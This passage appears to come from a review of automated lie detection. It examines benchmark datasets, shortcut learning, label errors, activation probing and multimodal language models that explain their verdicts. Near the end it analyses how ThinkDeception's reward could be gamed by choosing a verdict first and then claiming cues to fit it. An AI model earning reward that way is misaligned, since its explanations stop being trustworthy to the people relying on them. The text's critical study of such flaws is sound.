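Zero-shot models have less opportunity to learn a dataset's shortcuts. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) tested such models on the 121 trial clips, the 320 clips in the Miami database and 1,600 hotel reviews, half of them fake. They also tried few-shot prompts, with up to ten labelled examples, and fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on the task.

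Three models received text: OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Qwen2-VL received video, and MERaLiON-AudioLLM received sound, each with or without the transcript. For comparison, Miah and colleagues trained older kinds of neural network, including RoBERTa (a small language model) and a convolutional network (a type common in image recognition). The table gives the main results as percent accuracy. About half the items in each of the three datasets are lies, so guessing would give about 50%.

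| Model | Set-up | Input | Trial clips | Miami clips | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Zero-shot | Text | 54.7 | 49.6 | 52.4 |
| Gemma 2 | Zero-shot | Text | 67.8 | 52.4 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | Zero-shot | Text | 67.6 | 52.4 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | Best few-shot | Text | 71.7 | 57.0 | 62.9 |
| Gemma 2 | Best few-shot | Text | 71.7 | 55.1 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o | Best few-shot | Text | 79.6 | 55.7 | 74.5 |
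| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Zero-shot | Video | 52.1 | 50.0 | – |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Zero-shot | Video, text | 64.5 | 50.3 | – |
| Qwen2-VL | Zero-shot | Video | 51.2 | 50.3 | – |
| Qwen2-VL | Zero-shot | Video, text | 63.6 | 52.5 | – |
| MERaLiON-AudioLLM | Zero-shot | Sound | 66.9 | 49.1 | – |
| MERaLiON-AudioLLM | Zero-shot | Sound, text | 66.1 | 49.4 | – |
| Llama 3.1 | Fine-tuned | Text | 69.6 | 57.7 | 92.3 |
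| Gemma 2 | Fine-tuned | Text | 75.2 | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Qwen2-VL | Fine-tuned | Video | 57.9 | 52.2 | – |
| Qwen2-VL | Fine-tuned | Video, text | 71.9 | 56.3 | – |
| RoBERTa | Fine-tuned | Text | 76.3 | 67.9 | 88.1 |
| Convolutional network | Trained | Video | 82.1 | 54.1 | – |
| Convolutional network | Trained | Video, sound, text | 83.5 | 60.4 | – |

Every row has a higher score for the trial clips than for the Miami clips. The largest gap is for the convolutional network with video alone, 82% against 54%. Miah and colleagues say this is because real defendants show small expressions and movements that people lying on instruction can hide.

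Shortcuts such as recognising the speaker, or the speaker's sex, would produce the same gap. They are useless on the Miami database, where everyone tells two truths and two lies, but may help a good deal on the trial clips. Miah and colleagues describe a split that balances truths and lies in each part, but they do not describe keeping the test speakers out of the training data. Without that separation, the 82% is poor evidence that the network detected lies. The convolutional network follows the general design of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' system, though with different inputs, and its best score was 13 points below their 96%.

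Recognising speakers might also explain part of GPT-4o's improvement with labelled examples. It scored 71.7% when Miah and colleagues chose the examples at random, and 79.6% when they chose the truthful and deceptive transcripts most similar to the one being classified. Similar transcripts may well come from the same trial, or even the same speaker. But when they picked the ten most similar transcripts regardless of label, only about five on average shared the label of the transcript being classified, so GPT-4o couldn't have done well just by copying the majority label.

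Even a zero-shot model may have been trained on text that reveals the answers. The trials are famous, and some transcripts contain first names, such as Laci or Hemy, that appeared in years of news coverage. A model that identifies the case can use the reported verdict, and the verdict often determines the label.

The zero-shot models did little better than guessing when given only video. LLaVA-NeXT-Video had an accuracy of 50% and a macro-F1 of 33% on the Miami clips, the same scores a model would get by giving every clip the same answer. Miah and colleagues had it summarize the trial clips and found that it missed details. It reported minimal hand gestures for one woman, while the people who coded the clip had recorded complex hand movements.

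Adding written descriptions of behaviour to the transcript didn't help much either. With randomly chosen examples, a list of the hand-coded gestures in each trial clip raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about one point, but lowered Llama's by six and Gemma's by three.

Asking for an explanation after the answer lowered all three text models' accuracy on the trial clips, by one to four points in the few-shot tests. Asking Llama and Gemma to reason before answering lowered their accuracy more, to about 58% for both. The models' explanations suggest that some rules of thumb work better for courtroom statements than for ordinary conversation. Llama called 14 of the trial statements vague and judged them all deceptive, and it was right about 11. It also called 16 statements from the Miami database vague and judged them all deceptive, but it was right about only five.

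The benefit of fine-tuning is clearest on the hotel reviews, where it raised Llama's accuracy from 52% to 92%. But as Loconte and colleagues point out, the model may only have learned to tell paid writers from real guests. Miah and colleagues repeated the test with smartphone reviews, using honest and dishonest writers who all owned the phone and came from the same recruitment platform. Fine-tuned Llama scored 73% on these reviews.

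### How much 121 clips can show

With 121 clips, a model has to get at least 72 right (59.5%) before the 95% interval excludes guessing. But clips of the same person aren't independent, because they share a face, a voice, a trial and often a label. A standard correction divides the number of clips, n, to give an effective number:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of clips that the speaker of a typical clip contributes, about 7.8 in the set of 110. The correlation ρ measures how strongly a model tends to be right or wrong about all of one person's clips together. If ρ were 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, the 110 clips would carry about as much information as 36 independent ones. The interval around a score of 50% would then be ±16 points, compared with about ±9 if the clips were independent.

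*What People Choose Not to Say* (Bian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results, from tests of Qwen3-Omni, an open-weight model that takes both video and sound. Zero-shot, the model got 52.89% of the clips right, which matches 64 of 121. Its macro-F1 was 45%, so it must have given most of the clips the same verdict. Fine-tuning on trial clips raised its accuracy to 63.64%, or 77 clips. Training it on the paper's own benchmark before that fine-tuning raised accuracy to 68.60%.

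Even if the clips were independent, the intervals would run from 44% to 62% for the zero-shot score and from 55% to 72% after fine-tuning. If the two scores are treated as separate samples, the interval for the 13-clip gain runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of 23, although a clip-by-clip comparison could narrow it. The fine-tuned model did better than guessing, but its score of 64% is below the 70% achieved by predicting from the speaker's sex alone on Camara and colleagues' 110 clips.

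## Lies told on instruction in the laboratory

A clip from a court trial is mislabeled whenever the jury convicts an honest defendant. Laboratory researchers avoid this by telling people when to lie. Lloyd, Deska and colleagues (2017) recorded the 320 clips in the *Miami University Deception Detection Database* (MU3D) this way.

### Four statements from each speaker

Each of the 80 speakers picked one acquaintance she liked and one she disliked, then described each of them twice, once honestly and once pretending to feel the opposite.

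| | Says she likes the person | Says she dislikes the person |
|---|---|---|
| Really likes the person | Positive truth | Negative lie |
| Really dislikes the person | Positive lie | Negative truth |

*SVC 2025* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the speaking time as 45 seconds per statement. The speakers are 20 Black women, 20 Black men, 20 White women and 20 White men. Each speaker lies exactly twice, so neither identity nor sex predicts whether a statement is a lie. Half of the positive statements are true, so a cheerful tone doesn't predict it either.

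The labels still depend on what the speaker says she feels. If she has mixed feelings about the colleague she picked as "disliked", her positive lie may be partly sincere. Researchers can check claims about events more easily. For *I Told You So!*, seven people each described one real and one invented misfortune, such as an accident or a crime. All seven were acquaintances of the research assistants, so the true accounts could be verified.

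People find the MU3D clips about as hard to judge as other lies. Viewers judged 51.8% of the videos correctly, according to an August 2026 post by the blogger philosophybear. Dinges, Fiedler and colleagues (2023) found in *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* that the more anxious a speaker seemed, the less viewers trusted them, whether or not the speaker was lying.

Zero-shot language models do no better, with 49–53% accuracy in tests by Miah and colleagues. Markowitz and Levine included theories in their prompts. Across three of these theories, the share of MU3D statements called true ranged from 30% to 73%, but accuracy stayed between 51.7% and 54.0%.

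*Voting-based Multimodal Automatic Deception Detection* (2023) uses the wrong labels for MU3D. It describes the dataset as unlabelled, although the dataset's design determines which statements are lies. It counts a clip as truthful if more than 70% of viewers believed it, a threshold chosen because it gave the highest accuracy. A model trained on these labels learns to predict which speakers viewers believe, which has almost nothing to do with who is lying.

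### Other ways to get a lie on camera

A test that instructs people to lie can be unfair if the lies and truthful answers cover different topics. In *LoRA-like Calibration for Multimodal Deception Detection using ATSFace Data*, Hsiao and Sun (2023) asked university students to answer questions about school life and money truthfully, and to invent stories about various personal topics. Their system classified 79.6% of the clips correctly, but if the topics of the honest and invented answers didn't overlap, it could have relied on topic instead of detecting lies. MU3D avoids this problem because speakers lie and tell the truth about the same two people.

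In *Bag-Of-Lies* (Gupta, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019), 35 participants each described six to ten photos and chose for themselves whether to lie about each one. The 325 recordings, 162 of them lies, average only nine seconds. The researchers also tracked eye movements and, for some participants, measured brain activity through electrodes on the scalp.

Dinges and colleagues report that Gupta's team reached 57% accuracy with eye movements alone, 55% with video alone and 60% with video, sound and eye movements together. Adding brain activity gave 66% for the participants who had recordings of it. The eye-movement result may have little to do with lying, because an honest speaker has to look around the photo to describe it, while someone inventing a scene can ignore it.

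Letting people choose whether to lie makes the lies more natural, but some people may lie about most of their photos and others about hardly any. Recognising the speaker could then help a model, even though the whole collection contains almost equal numbers of lies and truths. MU3D avoids this problem.

Dinges and colleagues gave people a reason to lie. They asked 101 participants to roll a die in front of a webcam and report the result, and paid them one euro per point, except that a six paid nothing. The recordings showed that 59 reported the true number, 27 claimed a higher-paying roll than they had, and nine never rolled. Six claimed a lower-paying roll, so some of these false reports may have been mistakes rather than lies.

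Most participants who rolled a one or a six, the two worst results, claimed a four or a five. Most of the others were honest. The liars were therefore mostly people who had just had bad luck, so a classifier that detected their disappointment would appear to detect lies.

Cheating experiments have a similar weakness. *Can you spot a liar?* describes 20 of Levine's interviews with people who had been left alone with an answer sheet during an experiment. Their partner in the task secretly worked for the experimenter, so the researchers knew who had cheated. Nobody told the cheaters to deny it, but all the liars in such interviews are cheaters, and they may differ from honest participants in ways unrelated to the denial.

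### Denying a secret number

*MuDD* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses an old polygraph method called the Guilty Knowledge Test. Each of 130 university students secretly picked a number from 1 to 10. A recorded voice asked about all ten numbers in random order, then went through them again. Each student denied every number, and so lied twice and told the truth 18 times. Because every answer was a denial, the words give a model almost no help in telling the lies from the truth.

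A model that always answers "truthful" would be right 90% of the time. Jiang and colleagues therefore report the F1 score for lies, which is zero for such a model. However, a model that always answers "lie" scores 18.2%, because it catches every lie even though only 10% of its answers are correct. Their best system scored 16.7% from video and 20.1% from sound. Its areas under the ROC curve were 54.6% and 59.9%, so it ranked lies above truths slightly better than chance.

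These scores are low even though Jiang and colleagues trained the video and sound networks to imitate a second network that had learned to recognise a physical response to lying. Lying made the students sweat slightly, which changes how well the skin conducts electricity.

The system was much better at finding the secret number. Its first guess was right for 32.3% of students from video and 35.3% from sound, compared with 10% for random guessing. Finding the number only requires comparing a student's answers with one another, so constant fidgeting doesn't matter, whereas calling a single answer a lie requires a threshold that works for everyone. The 10% is a fair baseline only if the students chose all the numbers about equally often. If a quarter of them had picked seven, always guessing seven would score 25%.

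### What a small model's activations contain

philosophybear's post is mainly about a different way of using a language model. Instead of asking a model who was lying, philosophybear fed it the MU3D transcripts and examined its activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text. The model was Ministral-3-8B, a small base model, which means that its training taught it to continue text but not to answer questions.

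For each statement, philosophybear averaged the middle layer's activations over the whole text, which gave 4,096 numbers. Two logistic regressions, one for positive statements and one for negative ones, weighted these numbers to estimate the probability of a lie. Philosophybear trained each regression on seven-eighths of the speakers and used it to make predictions for the rest, repeating this until every speaker's statements had predictions. A copying error in one man's transcripts left 318 usable statements.

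The table shows the results, along with those of a simpler classifier that uses only word frequencies, giving more weight to rare words.

| Method | Single statements | Pairs | Pairs, with the speaker's other pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on activations | 74.8% | 87.4% | 94.3% |
| Classifier on word frequencies | 67.3% | 76.7% | 85.4% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | – | 69.2% | – |

The classifier, using only the words, judged 238 of 318 single statements correctly, or about 75% (95% interval about 70% to 79%). This is well above the viewers' 51.8%.

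Each pair consists of two positive or two negative statements by the same speaker, one true and one false. The classifier picked the lie in 139 of 159 pairs (87%). Most of the improvement over single statements probably comes from the format, since choosing between two statements is easier than judging one and should by itself raise accuracy from 75% to about 83%. Comparing a speaker with herself may have added a little, because it cancels out her usual way of talking. Hsiao and Sun saw the effect of differences between speakers in their own system, whose internal representations of the clips tended to group by person and did not separate lies from truths.

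ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, an OpenAI reasoning model, is far larger than Ministral but got only 110 of the same pairs right. philosophybear takes this to illustrate that a model's activations can contain an answer the model cannot give when asked. The comparison doesn't quite show that, because it involves two different models. The classifier had also trained on more than a hundred labelled pairs from MU3D, and even the word-frequency classifier beat ChatGPT after the same training. A fairer test would be to ask Ministral directly, or to give ChatGPT the labelled examples.

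For the last column, the classifier also received the speaker's other two statements with their correct labels. It then got 149 of 158 pairs right (94.3%), but those labels may have leaked the answer. For example, if a speaker's negative statement about Bob is labelled "true", she dislikes him, so any positive statement she makes about him must be a lie. A classifier that recognised Bob in both statements could infer this without detecting anything about how she talks. philosophybear tested whether the activations could be used to match statements about the same person, and this worked for only 21 of 79 speakers, slightly fewer than expected by chance. The post still calls the 94.3% result provisional.

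Mistakes on single statements were about equally common for Black and White speakers. The classifier wrongly labeled 21 of 80 truths by Black speakers and 19 of 79 by White speakers as lies, although a real difference could go undetected in samples this small. White participants in *Black and White Lies*, which used similar videos about personal relationships, were less even-handed and judged Black speakers truthful more often than they did White speakers.

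### Reading the feeling instead of the lie

The 74.8% could come from detecting speakers' real feelings rather than detecting lies. In MU3D's positive statements, every speaker claims to like someone, so the speakers who dislike that person are lying and the rest are telling the truth. In the negative statements, the liars are the speakers who like the person. Because philosophybear trained a separate classifier on each group of statements, both could have reached 100% just by working out how the speaker really felt.

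Testing a classifier on the group it wasn't trained on can help tell the two explanations apart. If the classifier trained on positive statements had learned signs of lying, such as vagueness, it should also find them when someone pretends to dislike a friend, and so pick the lie in more than half of the negative pairs.

A model that had learned to treat less affectionate descriptions as lies should do worse than guessing when it compares a speaker's two negative statements. It would label the harsher one a lie, but that one is probably true, because it describes someone she really dislikes. The other describes her friend, and some of her affection may show in it.

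The classifiers did significantly worse than chance when philosophybear switched them between groups. The activations for the four kinds of statement also fell roughly on one line, in the order true positive, false positive, false negative, true negative. We would expect this order if the line measures how warmly the speaker feels, with the lies in the middle because pretending only partly succeeds. philosophybear concludes that the classifier tracks hidden feelings about a person more than dishonesty.

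That seems right, though the test is stronger evidence against a general lie detector than for a classifier that detects only feelings. If the classifier detected only feelings, the pattern that separates lies from truths should reverse completely between positive and negative statements. philosophybear found the two patterns to be unrelated or only slightly opposed. Noise could explain some of the shortfall, since about 80 pairs are very few for estimating 4,096 weights. The classifier may also have detected some real signs of lying that the feelings outweighed.

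Training on both kinds of statement together might not solve the problem, because a network like RoBERTa can learn to answer "lie" when the speaker claims to like someone but sounds cold, or claims to dislike someone but sounds warm. Miah and colleagues did not separate the two kinds in their tests, where fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 67.9% on the transcripts.

Such a rule is reasonable for detecting lies about feelings, but it would be useless for checking an alibi, which is a claim about where someone was. The word-frequency classifier's scores also suggest that a method that works on statements about feelings may work less well on other lies. It scored 67% on single MU3D statements but only 55% on another collection of lies that philosophybear tried, which didn't limit speakers to their feelings about one person.

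Human viewers may respond to feelings too. In *Some Evidence That Truth-Tellers Are More Attractive Than Liars*, 290 people rated speakers from the positive MU3D clips without knowing that some were lying. Honest speakers seemed somewhat more attractive, but they were also the ones talking about someone they liked, so the viewers may have been responding to real affection. Only nine viewers mentioned possible lying when asked if anything had seemed unusual, which fits Levine's claim that people rarely consider deception without a prompt.

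philosophybear finds a detector of hidden feelings disturbing enough in its own right, since an authoritarian government could use one to find out what people really think of a person or an institution. So far the method needs many labelled statements of the same kind, and its most accurate version also needs statements by the same speaker that are known to be true or false.

### Low stakes and permitted lies

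The usual objection to laboratory lies is that the liar has nothing to fear. Camara and colleagues class both MU3D and Bag-of-Lies as low-stakes, and Dinges and colleagues note that Bag-of-Lies offered no reward for lying. If fear and guilt produce cues, a volunteer who feels neither will show fewer cues. Lin and colleagues support this with the 2003 meta-analysis of cues to lying, in which some cues were stronger when the liars were more motivated.

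*Deception detection, transmission, and modality in age and sex* raises the related objection that people who lie on instruction may feel less guilt or anxiety because the researcher is responsible for the lie. In the paper's experiment, speakers had no permission to lie, and judges who felt more confident were also more accurate, unlike in earlier studies. The paper attributes this to stronger emotional cues. That explanation is a guess, because the experiment had no comparison group of speakers who lied with permission.

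Permission to lie also affects whether these statements fully count as lies. An instruction to lie is good evidence that the speaker believes her statement is false, but weaker evidence that she wants anyone to believe it. The interviewees in *I Told You So!* had an audience to convince, because they knew that other people would later judge their honesty. It is less clear that a MuDD student wanted to be believed, since she denied a number to a recorded voice in an experiment where everyone expected her to deny it.

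There is less evidence that high stakes make lies easy to spot. Dinges and colleagues got better results on the trial clips than on any balanced low-stakes collection, but the trial clips also contain more shortcuts. People do poorly even when the stakes are extreme. When 231 people judged pleas for the return of missing relatives, half of which were made by the relatives' killers, they were right 52.5% of the time, perhaps because the people making honest pleas were also under great strain.

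The best argument for instructed lies is that researchers know almost for certain which statements are false. Wrong labels make a score hard to interpret. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, a detector whose true accuracy is a will appear to have an accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of labels are wrong, a perfect detector would score 90%, and one that is right 75% of the time would score 70%. Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because a model can learn the pattern and score above its true accuracy. Nobody knows the error rate for the trial clips. In MU3D, a label is wrong only if the speaker ignored her instructions or misjudged her own feelings.

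Many ordinary lies also have low stakes. Telling a friend that you like her new boyfriend when you can't stand him rarely has serious consequences, and it is close to what MU3D speakers did. A security service would need to know whether a cue found in such lies still appears when the speaker has a lot to lose. Researchers could test part of this and keep reliable labels by using the MU3D design but paying half of the speakers a large sum only if viewers believe them.

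## Game shows and tests on unfamiliar recordings

Television games in which people bluff for an audience fall between courtroom and laboratory recordings. The players want to win, and each round ends by revealing whether they lied. In *Audio-Visual Deception Detection*, Guo, Selvaraj and colleagues (2023) think such shows strike a good balance between motivated speakers, reliable labels and plentiful recordings.

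### Box of Lies

The first benchmark of this kind, *Box of Lies* (Soldner, Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea, 2019), uses 25 clips of a game from *The Tonight Show Starring Jimmy Fallon*. The clips contain 68 rounds between Fallon and 25 guests. In each round, a player picks one of nine boxes and describes the object inside, honestly or not. The opponent watches through a hole in a partition and guesses whether the description is true.

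They divided the conversations into 1,049 utterances and labelled each one deceptive unless it described the object accurately, because players generally aim to deceive. As a result, 862 utterances (82%) were labelled deceptive, although only 57% of the rounds were deceptive. One of the 862 is Fallon's question "Ever heard of a boy band called Backstreet Boys?" It may have been part of a bluff, but it can't be a lie because it doesn't state anything.

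The human score comes from the opponents' guesses, which were right in 38 of the 68 rounds (56%, 95% interval 44% to 67%), one fewer than if they had always given the more common answer. Soldner and colleagues report that players recognised 79% of the truths but only 24% of the lies, and suggest truth bias as the reason. But those percentages only fit 29 lies and 39 truths, and the totals in the paper are 39 lies and 29 truths, so Soldner and colleagues must have swapped the two classes somewhere. If the swap is in the guess results, players recognised 79% of the lies and only 24% of the truths, which would mean they were too suspicious rather than too trusting.

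Soldner and colleagues also trained a classifier on equal numbers of lies and truths. It reached 65% accuracy for all speakers and 69% for guests alone, which they describe as better than the players. The comparison isn't fair because the players judged whole rounds, while the classifier judged single utterances and was told how many earlier utterances were true and how many were false. Without those counts, it reached 62% for all speakers from words alone and 61% from hand-coded expressions and head movements. A later system, in *Multimodal deception detection using automatically extracted acoustic, visual, and lexical features*, reached 73% without hand coding.

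### DOLOS

Guo and colleagues built a larger benchmark, DOLOS, from 84 episodes of a British comedy show with two teams of three. A player reads out a statement about her life, such as the false claim "I have passed a toilet roll under the cubicle wall to Madonna!" The other team questions her, decides whether to believe the statement, and then learns whether it was true.

The researchers extracted passages in which the player talks about the statement, the voice is clear and the face is fully visible. This gave 1,675 clips, each 2 to 19 seconds long, of 213 people. Of these clips, 899 are deceptive and 776 are truthful. Six annotators also coded 25 facial and five vocal behaviours. Their average agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.50 to 0.65 after practice. These codes do not affect the truth labels.

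Each answer gets the same label as the statement the player is defending. Under questioning, the player with the Madonna story said she had gone to a particular nightclub and heard that Madonna would be there. She may really have gone, but a clip of her saying so would still be labeled deceptive.

Guo and colleagues' own system, PECL, adapts existing image and speech networks. It classified 64.8% of the clips correctly from face and voice, and 66.8% when it was also trained to predict the coded behaviours. Always answering "deceptive" would be correct for 53.7% of the collection. The system's best F1 score, 73%, is less impressive because always answering "deceptive" would score about 70%.

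Accuracy fell to 59% when they trained the system on men and tested it on women, or the reverse. They take this as a sign that gender matters, but splitting by gender also means that no speaker appears in both the training and test data. They don't describe separating speakers this way in the standard split. There are about eight clips per person, and all the clips from one round share a label, so recognising speakers could improve accuracy on that split, as it could on the courtroom clips.

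PECL does not use the players' words. Braverman, Maganti and colleagues (2025), in *DecepBench*, added transcripts to DOLOS, along with cues to deception from psychological research. They report better performance from all of these additions together, so the gain can't be attributed to the words alone. There is good reason to expect words to help, because a transcript lets a model judge whether a story is plausible and whether the answers fit together, which Levine considers more useful than demeanor. With celebrities, though, a language model might also have been trained on an interview that tells the real story.

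### What television adds to the behaviour

In both games, the speaker gains when the other side guesses wrong, so a player with a true statement has a reason to look dishonest. Guo and colleagues say the speaker's goal is to convince the other team that the statement is true, but under the rules they describe, that goal only makes sense when the statement is false. A player telling the truth may hesitate or smirk on purpose to deceive her opponents, and her clip would still carry the label "truthful".

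Soldner and colleagues assume that the stakes are high because the players perform in front of a big audience. A player whose lie fails may be embarrassed, but she loses only a round and may still get a laugh. She also has little reason to feel guilty, because lying is part of the show.

Editing is a separate problem. According to Guo and colleagues, 537 of the Box of Lies clips don't show the speaker's face, and in some others the sound doesn't match the person on screen. DOLOS avoids this by keeping only clear shots of the speaker. But the show's editors chose those shots, presumably knowing who was lying, and may have preferred different moments for liars and truth tellers. A model could learn those editing patterns instead of signs of lying.

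### Training on some collections and testing on another

One way to expose shortcuts is to train a model on some collections of recordings and test it on a different one. Splitting a single collection by speaker keeps familiar faces out of the test, but the training and test clips still share a studio, a type of lie, a way of assigning labels and usually a similar proportion of lies. If a model has learned patterns in how one show is edited, those patterns won't help it on an unfamiliar collection.

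A model may score lower on unfamiliar recordings even if it didn't rely on shortcuts. Someone inventing a story about Madonna may behave differently from someone pretending to like a colleague, so a real cue to one lie could be useless for detecting the other. The model's threshold may also be wrong for the new collection. And the test could miss shortcuts that happen to work in both collections.

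PECL did poorly on unfamiliar recordings. After training on DOLOS, it scored 57.5% on Bag-of-Lies and 56.2% on the courtroom clips. After training on Box of Lies, it scored 53.2% on both. *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (2024) then turned this kind of test into a benchmark. It compared training on one collection with training on several, combined in three ways: mixing the collections in every batch of clips, alternating between them batch by batch, or finishing one before starting the next.

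### The SVC challenges

The SVC (Subtle Visual Computing) challenges were competitions based on the same idea. In 2025, teams trained their models on the courtroom clips, Bag-of-Lies and MU3D, and the first test used Box of Lies. In 2026, the training data also included Box of Lies, and the first test used 382 clips from DOLOS. The organisers supplied measurements of faces and sound instead of the recordings. They ranked teams by accuracy and also reported F1 and the error rate (100% minus accuracy).

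A second stage followed each year, with 21 teams submitting final results in 2025 and 18 in 2026. Lin and colleagues and Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *SVC 2026*, give these scores for the top three:

| Year | Place | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1 | 62.44% | 43.89% |
| 2025 | 2 | 60.43% | 56.99% |
| 2025 | 3 | 58.93% | 45.33% |
| 2026 | 1 | 71.35% | 63.90% |
| 2026 | 2 | 57.62% | 7.69% |
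| 2026 | 3 | 57.22% | 11.31% |

Neither paper names the second-stage test set, states its base rate or gives a score for the organisers' baseline model, which combines networks for faces, expressions and sound. The rise from 62% to 71% may therefore reflect an easier test.

The 2025 accuracies are consistent with a test of 599 items. Together with the F1 scores, they imply that the winner correctly identified 88 items of the class that F1 targets and the runner-up 157, so the winner came first by doing better on the other class. Lin and colleagues' example submission includes a file called "SJ_BOL_EP3_lie_4". If the test files had names like that, their names contained the answers.

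In 2026, the runner-up's correct answers on the target class amounted to less than 2% of the test items. Nearly all its correct answers were on the other class, which must therefore have made up at least 56% of the test. Always choosing that class would have scored within two points of the runner-up.

The winning team probably did much better than it would have by giving the same answer every time. Its system converted measurements of facial movement and emotion into written descriptions of, for example, how active a muscle was. A language model then used these descriptions to rate the speaker's mental effort, conflicting emotions and suppressed emotion. The system combined these ratings with other inputs to reach a verdict.

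### Multimodal models that explain their verdicts

Three systems from 2026 also use language models, but they write out the evidence and reasoning behind each verdict. They are *DecepGPT* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), *DeceptionX* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) and *ThinkDeception* (Song, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Each is an existing multimodal model fine-tuned on recordings paired with written explanations.

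The table compares accuracy after training on other clips from the same collection with accuracy after training only on the other two collections. The PECL scores come from Huang and colleagues.

| System | Tested on | Same collection | Other two collections | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PECL | DOLOS | 64.8% | 54.5% | 10.2 |
| PECL | Bag-of-Lies | 59.5% | 51.3% | 8.3 |
| PECL | MU3D | 55.3% | 55.4% | −0.1 |
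| DeceptionX | DOLOS | 70.1% | 58.4% | 11.7 |
| DeceptionX | Bag-of-Lies | 61.4% | 56.3% | 5.1 |
| DeceptionX | MU3D | 60.6% | 56.4% | 4.2 |
| DecepGPT | DOLOS | 73.2% | 63.5% | 9.8 |
| DecepGPT | Bag-of-Lies | 63.5% | 59.6% | 3.8 |
| DecepGPT | MU3D | 61.3% | 57.2% | 4.0 |

On average, DeceptionX loses 7.0 points and DecepGPT loses 5.9. The drops are largest on DOLOS, which fits the suspicion that its repeated speakers and rounds help models. But without DOLOS, the models also have only 645 clips to train on, compared with about 1,100 in the ordinary test. For Bag-of-Lies and MU3D, the models trained on other collections had eight or nine times as many clips as in the ordinary test, and both DeceptionX and DecepGPT still did worse.

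DecepGPT's 57.2% on MU3D is probably the most credible sign of some general ability, because MU3D's design rules out shortcuts based on the speaker's identity or sex. It is also higher than human viewers' 51.8%. Still, with 320 clips, the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 63%.

The Bag-of-Lies results look weaker when accuracy and F1 are read together. DecepGPT's F1 rose from 64% to 72% when it was trained on other collections, even though its accuracy fell. If F1 was calculated with lies as the positive class, the two scores imply that DecepGPT called about nine in ten clips deceptive. The same calculation gives a similar share for DeceptionX. Both models seem to have carried over a threshold for labeling a clip deceptive that was much too low for these recordings.

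Both Huang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also compare their systems with zero-shot models, whose scores depend heavily on the set-up. On DOLOS, GPT-4o scored 66.4% when Huang and colleagues gave it only video, and 59.5% when Zhang and colleagues gave it video and sound. That gap is as large as many of the improvements in these papers. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, scored 62% on DOLOS and 52–53% on the two laboratory collections.

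### ThinkDeception and a second game-show collection

ThinkDeception has the highest scores on unfamiliar recordings. Song and colleagues trained it on DOLOS and on MDPE, a 2025 deception dataset that also records speakers' personality and emotional characteristics. It scored 76.8% on DOLOS and 77.6% on MDPE, compared with 71.2% on the courtroom clips and 69.4% on Box of Lies, which were both unfamiliar. The average for the unfamiliar collections is 6.9 points lower, but the two averages aren't directly comparable because Song and colleagues give no scores for training and testing on the courtroom clips or on Box of Lies.

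The courtroom result is the more impressive of the two. If Song and colleagues kept those clips out of training, as they say they did, ThinkDeception can't have learned from them that most of the women shown are labelled "deceptive". However, their collection of written explanations does include clips from both test sets. The Box of Lies score is hard to trust without knowing what share of the test utterances were deceptive. Always answering "deceptive" would score 82% on the full set of 1,049 utterances, and the paper doesn't mention balancing the classes.

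DecepGPT has the same problem on T4-Deception, a collection that Huang and colleagues made from American, German, Vietnamese and Bulgarian versions of *To Tell the Truth*. In the show, three contestants claim the same professional identity and two of them are lying. The collection has 1,695 clips of different people, so recognising a speaker doesn't help. DecepGPT averaged 62.6% when trained and tested on the same country, and 57.7% when trained on one country and tested on another.

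Huang and colleagues present the small difference as evidence that the model works across cultures. But two-thirds of the clips are lies, so always answering "deceptive" would score 66.7%, more than DecepGPT scored in any of the four countries. The test sets may have had a different proportion of lies. If two-thirds of the test clips were lies, the American F1 score could only refer to lies and the German one only to truths. Asking the model to pick the one honest contestant out of three would avoid the problem, since guessing would be right a third of the time.

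### Where the explanations come from

Language models drafted the explanations that all three systems learned from. For DecepGPT, GPT-4o described what was visible, a Qwen model described the sound, and GPT-4o combined the two into an argument, which people then corrected. For ThinkDeception, software measured facial movements, pitch and speaking rate, and Qwen3-Omni turned the measurements into step-by-step reasoning for psychologists to review. Zhang and colleagues used automatic filters and manual checks on their machine-written explanations.

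This can produce good descriptions, but it doesn't show which behaviours go with lying. Each training example has to end in the correct verdict, so its argument has to support that verdict whatever the speaker did. A pause can count as hesitation in one clip and as careful recall in another. One of ThinkDeception's published explanations cites "frequent gaze aversion" as a sign of deception, although pooled research shows no link between gaze aversion and lying.

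ThinkDeception's training may make this worse. It rewards the model for pointing out a conflict between the speaker's words, face and voice when the clip's label is "deceptive", and penalises it for doing so when the label is "truthful". The model can therefore earn the reward by choosing a verdict first, then claiming a conflict whenever that verdict is "deceptive". A separate reward depends on how well its descriptions of the face and voice match the measurements, which should limit outright invention.

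Most tests of the models' explanations measure how closely they resemble reference texts. On both Bag-of-Lies and MU3D, DeceptionX scores about 79% on Zhang and colleagues' measure of similarity, but only about 61% of its verdicts are correct. Its training also rewarded the same kind of similarity. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare DecepGPT's explanations with references that GPT-4o had helped write. Song and colleagues used both a model and human experts to judge ThinkDeception's explanations, which averaged 3.65 out of 5.

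Huang and colleagues had people compare 100 of DecepGPT's explanations with the original videos. The reviewers checked whether each cue was present, whether the model had described it correctly and whether the reasoning was coherent. This can catch a smile the model invented, but a real smile may still be unrelated to lying or to how the model reached its verdict. Researchers could test whether the smile affected the verdict by hiding it or replacing it with a neutral expression and seeing whether the model changes its answer. None of the three papers describes such a test.

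## Diplomacy messages marked by their senders

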